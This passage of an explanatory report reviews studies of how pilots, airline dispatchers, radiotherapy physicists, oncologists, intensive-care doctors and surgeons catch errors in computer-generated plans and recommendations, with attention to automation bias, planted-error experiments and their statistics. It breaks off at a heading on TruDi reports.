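Case 4 shows that pilots can disagree with the computer without being wrong. A thunderstorm near Dallas was drifting northeast, and the computer suggested passing north of it. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but it kept the aircraft away from the storm's path. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route, with no clear difference among the three groups. Both routes were acceptable, and the choice depended on how much extra time and fuel a pilot would accept for more safety.

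### Do dispatchers respond in the same way?

Airline dispatchers also review routes. They work on the ground, planning flights before departure and helping to reroute them in the air. Pasha Saleh, a pilot with Alaska Airlines, told Popular Science in *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* that the dispatcher and the captain share legal responsibility for every flight.

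Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) cover both the dispatchers and the pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. A system is brittle if it fails in situations that its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. Smith and colleagues conclude that this safeguard works less well if the computer makes its suggestion early in the person's thinking, because the suggestion can then affect how the person assesses the situation and evaluates other solutions.

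The 1997 follow-up also includes dispatchers, which makes it less likely that the findings apply only to pilots. Its 30 pilots are the same ones as in the original study, so only the dispatchers add new evidence. The dispatchers worked through the same four cases, so the follow-up still tests only one bad suggestion, with one kind of flaw.

The conclusion about assessing the situation matters for plans in general. A reviewer is supposed to compare the plan with the facts, but seeing the plan first can influence which facts the reviewer looks up, as with the pilot who compared fuel and time before he looked at the weather.

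### Helping pilots choose an airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tried giving pilots support for their own reasoning instead of a finished answer. They studied diversions, in which a flight cannot reach its destination and the crew must choose another airport. Thirty-two professional pilots each sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320, with a tablet beside them, and faced three emergencies. Each pilot used one of four versions of a program, with eight pilots per version.

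The plain version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. Another version recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. A third recommended nothing but highlighted possible problems at the surrounding airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. The fourth highlighted these possible problems during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, not from machine learning.

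The scenario for testing bad advice was a flight from Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The program's top recommendation was Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and its usual alternate. But the program did not consider traffic, and many other flights would also divert there. Hanover had filled up in the real incident on which the scenario was based.

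With the plain list, one of the eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With recommendations alone, six of the eight did. This difference (p ≈ 0.04, two-sided Fisher's test) is stronger evidence than the storm case that a bad suggestion can mislead pilots. Four pilots did so with hints alone and three with both hints and recommendations, but neither result differs significantly from the plain list.

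The researchers had told the pilots that the program considered only what the table displayed, and the table had no column for traffic. Six pilots still overlooked traffic. The Texas route had a similar problem, because the calculation left out the forecast's uncertainty. Both plans looked good on every measure the computer displayed, and the problem was something it had left out. Pilots who spend their time checking the displayed measures won't find such an omission.

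Two pilots in the recommendation group did think of the traffic. Both had set the recommendations aside at first and looked for an airport themselves. Two people are too few to establish anything, but their behaviour fits the researchers' explanation. Pilots can use whatever they know when they start from the emergency and work towards an airport, but if they start from a recommended airport, they tend to look only for reasons against it.

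This experiment also roughly compares assessments with plans, since the hints describe airports and the recommendations name where to go. Six of the eight pilots given recommendations went wrong, compared with four of the eight given hints. This difference is in the same direction as in the icing experiment but could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.61). The pilots given hints had also been using the program before the emergency began, so the two groups differed in preparation as well as in the type of advice.

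Hints can also push people towards a worse plan when they overemphasise a correct assessment. The program marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good choice. Pilots with the plain list considered the wet runway unimportant and mostly went to Berlin. Some who saw the red marks agreed that it was unimportant but still leaned towards Hanover.

The medical emergency in the same study shows that acceptance rates can be misleading. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the program recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected some resistance because four other pilots had told them beforehand that they would rather go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. All 16 pilots who saw the recommendation chose Casablanca, but so did all eight who had only hints and seven of the eight who had the plain list.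 They seem to have chosen it because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro, so the recommendation may have had little or no influence.

Recommendations did not save time compared with hints, because pilots had to check them. In an engine failure, pilots decided faster with any of the three kinds of support than with the plain list. The average saving was 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with hints and 119 with both, although the evidence for recommendations alone was weaker (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many of them had already picked Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their choice.

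Pilots could also edit the criteria behind a recommendation. When the program did not recommend their favourite airport, some relaxed criteria they considered unimportant until it did, then took the result as confirmation. One pilot could not get the program to recommend his choice, which made him reconsider. Editing lets pilots correct criteria that don't suit the situation, but a recommendation adjusted to match a pilot's own view no longer gives him an independent opinion.

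Some pilots suggested showing recommendations only after they had decided for themselves. One compared this with good teamwork in the cockpit, where a captain holds back an opinion so that the first officer will give an independent one. Such a delay would be a cognitive forcing function, but it would take up time in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues favour a more gradual approach, keeping pilots involved throughout the flight. This preparation helped most in the medical emergency, but it was of little use when Hamburg closed, because the pilots had mostly prepared for having to land quickly.

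### Route suggestions at airlines today

Airline software now does much of the work that pilots in the sketching group did by hand. Zoran Savic, who manages flight-planning products at the vendor Flightscape, told Aviation Week in *From Reactive to Predictive* that the level of automation "has increased dramatically". Few figures on how often dispatchers accept route suggestions are public, and most of those come from companies that sell the software.

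In mid-2020, Alaska Airlines began a six-month trial of Flyways, an AI tool that suggests new routes as conditions change. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. Popular Science gives the average time saved as 5.3 minutes per flight. The tool's maker, Airspace Intelligence, advertises "55% optimized flights" in a case study, but this can't be compared with the 32% because it counts flights rather than suggestions. A dispatcher could reject three suggestions for a flight and accept a fourth, and the flight would still count as optimised.

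An acceptance rate of 32% does not show that dispatchers review suggestions critically. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 suggestions are dangerous and dispatchers accept 320. The rate is 32% whether those 320 include none of the dangerous routes or all 20. Dispatchers may also turn down sound routes because they have no time to coordinate a change.

When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for the reason, such as weather, and uses the answer to improve. But if accepting a route requires no explanation, this makes rejecting one slightly more work. In the experiment with company emissions tables, people who had to supply a correction flagged fewer wrong values. Answering a short question is much less work than supplying a correction, but a dispatcher with many flights to handle would have to do it repeatedly.

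Skywise (2026) describes newer software that lets dispatchers at the cargo airline Kalitta Air compare several complete routes by fuel burn, distance, cost, time and payload. The company reports shorter planning times from a test between Brussels and Cincinnati. Layton and colleagues had similarly proposed showing the best route on each side of a storm, hoping that having to choose would make people look at the weather. They also warned that people might consider only the routes shown. Totals for fuel and time help dispatchers compare costs, but they would not have revealed the danger of the Texas route.

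Jeppesen sells a tool that looks for better routes after the airline has filed a flight plan, because winds and airspace restrictions change before departure. The dispatcher already has a plan when the suggestion arrives, which may make it easier to judge the new route critically. But the original plan probably came from software too. The tool also searches across hundreds of flights per shift, so a dispatcher may have little time for each suggestion.

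An airline could find out how many bad routes its dispatchers approve by planting errors in some of the routes they review, as researchers have already done with radiotherapy plans.

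## How many errors do clinicians catch in computer-made treatment plans?

Radiotherapy is one of the few fields in which researchers have planted errors in computer-made plans and counted how many the reviewers found. About half of all cancer patients receive radiotherapy, and each of them needs an individual plan. Making one takes five steps:

1. Staff take a CT scan of the patient.
2. An oncologist outlines the *clinical target*, which is the visible tumour plus nearby tissue where cancer may have spread too thinly to see. The oncologist also outlines the organs that the beams should spare.
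3. The team adds a margin of several millimetres, because patients and their organs move. The enlarged shape is the *planning target*, which the dose has to cover.
4. The oncologist prescribes a dose and sets limits for the organs.
5. A planner or a program chooses the beams, calculates the dose throughout the body, and adjusts the beams until the dose meets the goals.

The outlines are assessments, while the margin, prescription and beam settings belong to the plan. The fifth step takes everything before it as given.

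Software now does much of this work. *Contouring in transition* surveyed 163 people in German-speaking countries, mostly oncologists and physicists, and about two thirds said they routinely used AI outlines.

The oncologist approves the plan, and a medical physicist reviews it before treatment starts. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* recommends several layers of review for high-risk items. Many departments also hold *chart rounds*, usually once a week. According to *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology*, physicians, physicists and other staff at these meetings review the charts of everyone who has started treatment since the last one, so some patients have already received radiation. Chart rounds average about 2.7 minutes per plan, according to *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation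 Therapy* cites an experiment in which physicians at chart rounds missed 45% of simulated errors.

The physicist's review takes longer and comes earlier, and most planted-error studies test this step.

### Five errors in ten plans

Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, tested how well physicists review plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, which automates both outlining and planning. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is developing the system for clinics with few specialists. Eight of the centre's physicists, each with at least two years of clinical experience, reviewed ten of the system's plans for cancers of the cervix, chest wall, and head and neck.

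Five of the plans contained a planted error. One treated the wrong side of the body. In another, the system had not identified the *isocentre*, the point where the machine aims its beams. A third had a misplaced reference point, which the system uses to set the edge of the treated area. In the fourth, the dose did not cover the target properly. The fifth had a faulty *normalisation*, the step that scales the whole dose, so the dose was too high or too low.

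The physicists first reviewed the plans in their usual way. Two weeks later they reviewed ten new plans with similar errors, using a 90-item checklist that the researchers had compiled from professional guidelines and an analysis of how the system can fail. After the physicists complained about the checklist's length, the researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 physics residents, six with the checklist and eight without.

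| Errors found | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists: all errors | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Physicists: wrong normalisation | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Physicists: poor target coverage | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Residents: all errors | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Residents: poor target coverage | 0 of 8 | 1 of 6 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the physicists (p = 0.02) but not for the residents (p = 0.08).

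With the checklist, the physicists found eight more errors in total, four in normalisation and four in target coverage. If each set of plans had one error of each type, they found 21 of the 24 other errors both with and without the checklist. Errors in the isocentre and reference point were the easiest to find in both groups, which Nealon and colleagues attribute to how clearly the system's report displays them. The checklist helped with errors that were less obvious from the report.

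The checklist did little to help residents catch errors in target coverage, probably because they lacked the experience to judge where the target should be. Targets based on lymph node regions are hard to make out on a scan. A checklist can remind reviewers to look at the target, but they still have to know what a correct target looks like. The residents also said they spent less time on each plan than the physicists did.

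The checklist's measured effect may be unreliable for three reasons. All the physicists used it in the second round, after practising on ten of the system's plans. The researchers assigned residents at random, but some in the checklist group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. The planted errors came from the same analysis of the system's failures that shaped the checklist, so the study tested the checklist on problems it was designed to catch. The checklist might help much less with unforeseen failures.

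The residents' figures are also inconsistent. Nealon and colleagues report a mean of 2.9 errors found without the checklist, but 21 errors among eight people is 2.6 each. A mean of 2.9 would imply about 23 errors, or 58%, and would reduce the checklist's benefit from 18 percentage points to about 12. A conference abstract on the same work, *The Development and Validation of a Physics Safety Checklist* (2022), gives 52.5%, which fits the count of 21. But the abstract lists a wrong prescription among the planted errors where the paper lists a wrong normalisation. These may be two names for the same error, but a wrong prescription could be much easier to spot.

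Half of the plans contained an error, a far higher share than a physicist would see at work, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The researchers also don't report how often reviewers flagged a sound plan. Above all, the reviewers saw no human-made plans, so the study can't show whether errors are harder to find in computer-made ones.

### Comparison with ordinary plan review

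The nearest comparison is an earlier experiment on ordinary plan review. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) put 17 errors into six mock treatment charts, choosing frequent and severe ones from incident reports. Eight physicists found the errors in 67% of 113 opportunities (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%).

This is almost the same as the 68% for automatic plans without a checklist, but it is weak evidence that automation makes no difference. For 27 errors caught out of 40, the same kind of interval is 52% to 80%, so the true rates could easily differ by ten points or more. As with the emissions tables, the overall rate also depends on the type of error. The physicists in the earlier experiment noticed 92% of mismatches between the planned and prescribed doses. They spotted a wrong isocentre 93% of the time in the simulated X-ray images,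 but only 38% in the planning software.

No reviewer noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan, but only a handful of reviews included this error, so the confidence interval for the detection rate goes up to 39%.

Other checks may catch errors that the physicist misses. Nealon and colleagues cite a study by Ford and colleagues in which physicists' review detected 63% of errors and all the checks together detected 97%. By those figures, the other checks caught about 92% of the errors the physicists missed.

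### A good plan for the wrong target

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (PTV is the planning target volume), tested what happens when an early input is wrong. They used a prototype of the same planning system in which a user types in the targets, prescription and margins, and the program does the rest. They made plans for 20 prostate cancer patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five. Two of these five plans had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60. Four had a margin of 3 mm all round instead of the hospital's standard 4 to 6 mm, which depended on the direction and the target. One plan had both errors.

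Five physicists reviewed all 20 plans. They had the standard to compare with, but not the form with the typed values. Four noticed the wrong dose in the first batch of ten plans, and three noticed it in the second. None of them questioned a correct prescription. The detection rate was 70% if both batches count equally, although Court and colleagues report 80% overall.

Margins were much harder to judge. Two physicists did not comment on margins and so missed all four errors. The other three flagged all four, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins, which a count of the errors they found would not show. Of their 43 flags, 12 were right. If they did the same in a clinic where one margin in 100 was wrong, fewer than 2% of their flags would be right.

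Margins are hard to check because they are three-dimensional and reviewers usually measure them by hand. Recreating the margin in another program isn't conclusive either, since different programs expand the same shape slightly differently. Court and colleagues tried putting the words "NonStandardMargin" in the target's name, and later added an outline with a 5 mm margin for comparison, but neither helped. The physicists paid little attention to the names, possibly because they didn't expect to find margin information there.

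The dose still looked right. The standard required at least 98% of the prostate's planning target to receive 57 gray or more. The median dose to that 98% was 59.0 gray when measured on the targets that were too small, so the plans passed, but it was only 56.2 gray on the correct targets. The plans for the seminal vesicles and lymph nodes also passed on the small targets and fell short on the correct ones.

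This shows that an early mistake can leave no trace in the numbers that reviewers check most readily. It does not prove that the good dose figures made anyone less careful, since two physicists never checked the margins and might have skipped them even if the dose had looked poor.

An early mistake can also survive because each reviewer thinks catching it is someone else's job. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), Nealon, Douglas and colleagues deleted ten slices from one target, leaving visible gaps, then asked physicists to approve the outlines before the same system computed a plan. Testing restarted after the first physicist's session exposed a software fault, and the remaining three physicists all missed the gaps.

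The reviewers mostly treated the approval as a task to get through, and several said that outlining was not part of their job. They did not feel comfortable questioning the system or the physicians' judgement, but they rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5. They did not think of their approval as a safety check, although an organisation might have relied on it as one.

Reviewers of the other inputs did better. Radiation oncology residents compared typed treatment requests with the prescriptions, and two of the first four missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes. After the researchers rearranged the form to separate the left side from the right, five new residents found every error. Four of five radiation therapists caught every problem in a set of CT scans. The fifth pointed out all the problems aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway, a failure that would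 not show up in a study that counted only what reviewers noticed.

### Correcting an AI outline

If physicists leave the target to the oncologist, the oncologist's ability to correct a wrong outline matters a lot. It matters most in *adaptive radiotherapy*, where the team makes a new plan at the start of a session because the patient's organs have moved. Software transfers the target from an earlier scan to the new one, and a physician corrects it while the patient waits.

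In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) gave 13 physicians outlines of bladder cancer targets that different algorithms had transferred. The physicians did not know which algorithm had produced each outline. For 13 small patches where two algorithms' outlines differed by more than 5 mm, the researchers used nearby landmarks to work out the right position.

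The physicians did not fully correct the outlines, so the algorithm they started from still affected the result. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the patch that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so a patch 10 mm out of place would end up about 7 mm out of place. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, while another on average removed none of it. Physicians with more than two years of outlining experience left somewhat less of the error than those with less experience.

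Combining the corrections of all 13 physicians into a consensus outline still left about 62% of the original error. The physicians' mistakes did not cancel out, as unrelated mistakes usually do when averaged, because all 13 had started from the same wrong outline and tended to stop short of the right position. Adding reviewers may therefore do little good if they all begin with the same machine output.

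The researchers chose patches where the algorithms disagreed strongly, all from one hospital, so the 70% figure may not apply to outlines in general. The patches were small, and the margin around the target can absorb part of the error. After correction, the dose was still too low in 8% of the patches with a 7 mm margin and in 23% with a 3 mm margin. A poor outline would therefore be more dangerous if the margin were too small, an error that physicists reviewing the prostate plans often missed.

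No one in this experiment drew the target from scratch, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without the software. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, made that comparison with two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience. They outlined prostates by hand and, two months later, by editing an AI's outlines. The researchers compared the results with a consensus outline from three experts, using the *Dice coefficient*. For two shapes A and B, this is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes,

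2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for shapes that don't overlap.

The AI's own prostate outlines scored 0.74. Editing raised this to 0.81 for one oncologist and 0.80 for the other, but the outlines they drew by hand had scored 0.85 and 0.83. The oncologists agreed more when they used the AI, with the overlap between their outlines rising from 0.78 to 0.89. A hospital that judged the software only by how well its doctors agreed would therefore have missed the loss of accuracy. For organs with clearer edges, such as the bladder, the edited outlines were mostly as good as or better than those drawn by hand.

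Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation, but the oncologists may also have decided that the AI's outlines were good enough and not worth more time. The new plan made from each set of outlines always met the hospital's dose criteria, which supports the second explanation. But the researchers seem to have checked each plan's dose against the same outlines they used to make it. The prostate plans with wrong margins passed that kind of test too, so passing it doesn't show that the edited outlines were good enough.

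AI outlines can also make the final result better. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared outlines for 150 rectal cancer patients before and after a hospital in Beijing introduced an AI outlining system and later updated it. The first version's organ outlines had an average overlap of 0.80 with those doctors drew by hand before the system was introduced. Once doctors started from the AI outlines, the overlap with their final versions was 0.88. The software was the same, so the doctors' outlines had probably moved closer to the software's. The overlap for the treatment target changed little, from 0.87 to 0.88.

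In a separate test on 21 patients, the updated version cut outlining time by about 59% compared with drawing by hand. It also produced the most accurate targets, with an overlap of 0.94 with the reference. The reference came from the hospital's own reviewed outlines, and the software was trained on the hospital's data, which probably favoured the software. Still, the result fits the bladder experiment. If doctors correct only part of the difference between the AI's outline and the right one, the accuracy of their final outline depends partly on how good the AI's outline was.

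### Drug doses for sepsis

A radiation plan is usually complete before treatment starts, but doctors in intensive care adjust treatment as the patient changes. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need fluids and *vasopressors* (drugs that raise blood pressure). Too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows the best dose for a given patient, so researchers have trained AI systems on past cases to recommend doses.

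*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports how 38 doctors responded to such advice. The doctors worked in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients, they first prescribed doses for the next hour. They then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and could change their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

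The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for help from a senior colleague raises the share for unsafe recommendations to 92%. In the other 8% of unsafe cases, the doctor neither stopped the dose nor asked for help. In their summary, Festor and colleagues compare the 92% with the 29%, but the 29% does not include requests for help, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare.

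These doctors seem to have done better than the physicists who reviewed radiotherapy plans without a checklist, but their task was easier. They had to judge two doses instead of a whole plan, the unsafe doses were extreme, and there was no time pressure. They had also committed to their own doses first. A doctor who has just prescribed a small dose will probably notice when the AI recommends a huge one. The physicians who corrected bladder outlines, by contrast, started with only the algorithm's version. Some of the pilots who tested software for choosing an airport had also suggested seeing the recommendation after making their own decision. But Festor and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't say how much the order helped.

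The AI influenced the doctors even though they prescribed first. After seeing its advice, they changed their own doses in 46% of all cases. The researchers found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice in how far doctors moved from their original dose towards the AI's. A doctor might therefore refuse to let the AI give an unsafe dose and still move their own dose towards it.

Other people on the ward can also affect the decision. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe recommendation. Junior doctors also asked for senior help more often than senior doctors did (70% vs. 28%), but this would protect patients only if someone senior were available.

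Explanations of the AI's advice might help doctors reject bad recommendations. In this experiment, each recommendation came with four explanations: a comparison of the recommended dose with alternatives, a prediction of how the dose would affect the risk of death, a list of the patient data that had mattered most, and similar cases from the training data. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the 38 doctors looked.

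The doctors' eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors also didn't look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They apparently recognised a strange dose by comparing it with what they already knew, without trying to find the AI's mistake.

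This is weak evidence that explanations are useless. With only 19 doctors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. More importantly, each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them closely would have done little to help a doctor tell the two apart. The study does give a reason to distrust doctors' own reports of what helps them. They rated the explanations as fairly useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type had no clear relation to how much they looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment with people outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was good.

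The doctors made only one decision per patient, while real treatment would involve many. Suppose an AI recommends a dose every hour for three days, and 1% of its recommendations are unsafe. If doctors fail to stop 17% of those, as in the simulation, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.17)⁷² ≈ 12%.

They would also stop about 21 of the roughly 71 safe recommendations. The 1% is invented, and the calculation treats every hour as a separate case, although real hours are connected. A dose that is too low at noon can leave the patient's blood pressure dangerously low an hour later, and a large dose may then be the right choice. A doctor who reviews only the second dose could correctly approve it without noticing that the first was a mistake.

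## What happens when surgeons follow a computed path?

Surgeons who accept a computed path follow it themselves, whereas a doctor who approves a drug dose can usually leave a nurse or a pump to give it. The surgeons are often working in a part of the body they can barely see, and they depend on the same computer to know where their instrument is.

In surgical navigation, a camera tracks the instrument, and a screen shows its tip on an earlier scan of the patient. This reported position is an assessment. Some systems also propose a plan, such as a route to a blocked sinus. The surgeon checks progress along the route by watching the reported position, so an error in that position can make a good plan fail and also hide the failure.

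### A good path in the wrong place

Before the system can report a position, it has to match the patient's body to the scan, a step called *registration*. It looks for a rotation *R* and a shift *t* that map each point *x* on the patient to the point *Rx* + *t* in the scan. Some systems use markers on the skin that also appear in the scan. Others use X-rays taken in the operating room. For these, a program calculates what an X-ray of the scanned body would look like from a certain angle, compares it with the real X-ray, and adjusts its estimate of *R* and *t* until the two match.

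Suppose the registration is off by an error *e* near the target, so that

displayed position = true position + *e*.

The surgeon moves the instrument until its displayed position matches the planned one. Its actual position is then the planned position minus *e*. The screen shows no gap whether *e* is 0.2 millimetres or 5 millimetres. The radiotherapy plans with wrong margins passed their dose criteria for a similar reason.

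A small rotation error can also look harmless near the centre of rotation and matter farther away. If the registration is wrong by an angle θ, a point at distance *d* from the centre is displaced by 2*d* sin(θ/2). A one-degree error therefore displaces a point by 0.35 mm at a distance of 20 mm and by 1.7 mm at 100 mm. Spinal surgery may not allow that much error. *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracy requirements for spinal procedures that range from 3.8 mm down to zero.

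Surgeons can test a registration by touching a known landmark with a tracked probe and checking whether the screen shows the probe there. *Registration Sanity Check for AR guided Surgical Interventions* recommends testing at least three points that do not lie on a line, since a check at one point can miss a rotation. It also recommends repeating the check, because the patient or the tracking markers may move during the operation. In spinal surgery, the vertebrae also move relative to each other when the patient breathes or the surgeon pushes on them, so a registration that is right for one vertebra may be wrong for another some distance away. *Intraoperative Error Propagation in 3-Dimensional Spinal Navigation From Nonsegmental Registration* investigates this problem.

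### Can people see a bad registration?

Cho and colleagues tested whether people can judge registrations by eye, and whether an AI can help them. They trained the AI on X-rays and scans of five cadaver pelvises to accept registrations with an average error below 2 mm and reject the rest. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 registrations on their own, 12 with the AI's verdict, and 12 with the verdict and an explanation. The explanation included a heat map of the image areas that influenced the AI. The researchers chose engineers because technical staff rather than surgeons may do checks like this.

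The participants often did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. The researchers had included equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so they reweighted the results to reflect how often the AI makes each kind of mistake. After reweighting, people were right 55% of the time alone, 71% with the AI's verdict, and 68% when they also saw its explanation. The AI on its own was right 76% of the time. Participants would have done better by always agreeing with it, so they must also have overruled it in many cases where it was right.

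Always agreeing with the AI would still have been dangerous. It correctly accepted 22.6% of all registrations and wrongly accepted 18.8%, so about 45% of those it accepted were bad. (This assumes that a "positive" in the paper is an acceptable registration, which fits the reported shares.) Bad registrations made up 72% of the test set, so a person who rejected everything would have been right 72% of the time, slightly more often than people with the AI's help. An operating room should have far fewer bad registrations, so a smaller share of those the AI accepts there would be bad.

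With five participants, the difference between 71% and 68% means very little. Participants rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness, although it didn't make them more accurate. In the sepsis experiment, too, doctors' ratings were a poor guide to what helped them.

*Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, tested whether people look harder when a patient seems to be at risk. Volunteers from a university judged registrations of a single vertebra either in an office or in a mock operating room, where accepting a registration made a robot arm move as if to insert a needle into a draped dummy. The nine people in the mock operating room clicked to compare the images about twice as often as the nine in the office (p = 0.022), and they felt a greater need to be careful. Their accuracy was not significantly different, at 73% against 70% in the office (p = 0.66).

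Looking more closely therefore didn't clearly help, but with nine people in each group and six cases per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Surgeons might also do better than students because they know what the anatomy should look like. The radiotherapy residents with a checklist often didn't know this.

### A drill that stops by itself

*Navigated control* does more than report the drill's position. Someone first marks on the scan the region where it is safe to drill. During the operation, the system tracks the drill and switches it off at the border of that region. The computer therefore enforces a plan that a person made.

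In *Auswirkungen von Navigated-Control (NC) Systemen auf die Leistung*, Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2011) tested navigated control with 14 people who were finishing medical school or had just finished. Each operated on an artificial skull once with the system and once without it, and half used the system first. They had to remove infected bone behind the ear without injuring nearby structures such as the facial nerve and the sigmoid sinus, a large vein. They had practised on skulls with ordinary anatomy, but in the test skulls the vein was in an unusually exposed position.

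| Average, unless stated otherwise | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury to the vein | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Duration | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload as participants rated it (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Correct answers about the anatomy (of 3) | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| Bone removed that should have stayed | 1,793 mm³ | 464 mm³ |
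| Bone left that should have gone | 449 mm³ | 688 mm³ |

Three injuries against none could be chance (p = 0.25 in an exact paired test). Laser measurements of the bone removed from the same skulls are better evidence that the system made the operation safer. *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses* (Luz, Manzey and colleagues, 2012) reports that participants removed far less healthy bone with the system (p < 0.001), but also left more infected bone behind (p = 0.02), which could let the infection return. The researchers compared each skull with the one an experienced surgeon had picked as the best. That skull had been drilled with the system, so the comparison may slightly favour the system.

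Heart rate and blood pressure rose less with the system, even though participants felt they were working harder. Participants also had less attention to spare, since they were slower to press a pedal in response to a sound.

To measure situation awareness, the researchers interrupted each operation and asked four sets of questions. Participants with the system were about as good as those without it at judging the drill's distance from critical structures, listing the steps they had completed and estimating the time left. They did worse only on questions about the patient's anatomy, and that difference would not be statistically significant in a two-sided test. The effect is weak, but if it is real, it matters for review because someone who doesn't know where the vein lies can't tell that the border is misplaced.

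The experiment didn't include a false registration or a misplaced border, so it can't show how many participants would have noticed one. The system did make a cruder error, often stopping the drill far from any border because the camera had lost sight of it. Participants couldn't immediately tell these false stops from real ones and had to look up from the microscope to check the screen. Luz and colleagues blame the false stops for much of the extra time and frustration. They also suspect that some participants mistook a false stop for a real border and stopped drilling there too early, which would explain the infected bone they left. If so, these participants followed a wrong instruction with no visible sign that anything had gone wrong. The researchers didn't count how often this happened.

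Experience shortens the operation, but surgeons are still slower with the system. Seven experienced ear, nose and throat surgeons took 34 minutes with it and 23 without it, and reported a higher workload when using it. There is little evidence that training with the system stops beginners from learning the operation. The same research group trained 21 medical students over five sessions, about half of them with the system. When all the students then operated without it, none injured a critical structure. But a five-session study is too short to show much about how ten years of using automatic stops would affect a surgeon.

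These researchers later had 18 surgeons operate with navigated control, with a less automated system that only gives information, and with no navigation. The information-only system was as good as navigated control for safety and for the surgeons' physical stress. Operations took less time with it, and it had milder effects on workload and situation awareness. Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, found a similar pattern in the literature. Both kinds of system have safety benefits, but those that intervene can lengthen operations and make them feel harder, while those that only inform seem to shorten operations and make them feel easier.

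This favours assessments over enforced plans, but for a different reason than the icing experiment, where the advice was wrong. In surgery, the drawbacks appeared while the system was protecting the patient as intended. Better tracking could remove some of them, and sounding a warning or slowing the drill might interrupt surgeons less than stopping it completely.

### Keeping inside the border

The amount of bone that surgeons remove also shows how closely they follow the marked region. Luz and colleagues cite two earlier simulation studies of navigated control. In one, surgeons removed 34% to 40% less bone than the region allowed. In the other, on the spine, they left an average of 2.1 to 2.7 mm of bone above the border.

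The border marks the most that a surgeon can safely remove, not the best result, so a hospital would be wrong to count these differences as disagreement with the plan. Surgeons who stay well inside the border may be using it as a safeguard while following their own judgement about the infection, or they may be stopping early because they don't trust it or because of false stops. The hospital can't tell which from the volume alone.

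The safest way to use a computed limit is probably to keep some distance from it. A surgeon who stays 2 mm away from the border has some protection against a registration error of 1 mm. There is no such margin when the surgeon is supposed to stay exactly on a computed path.

### The TruDi reports

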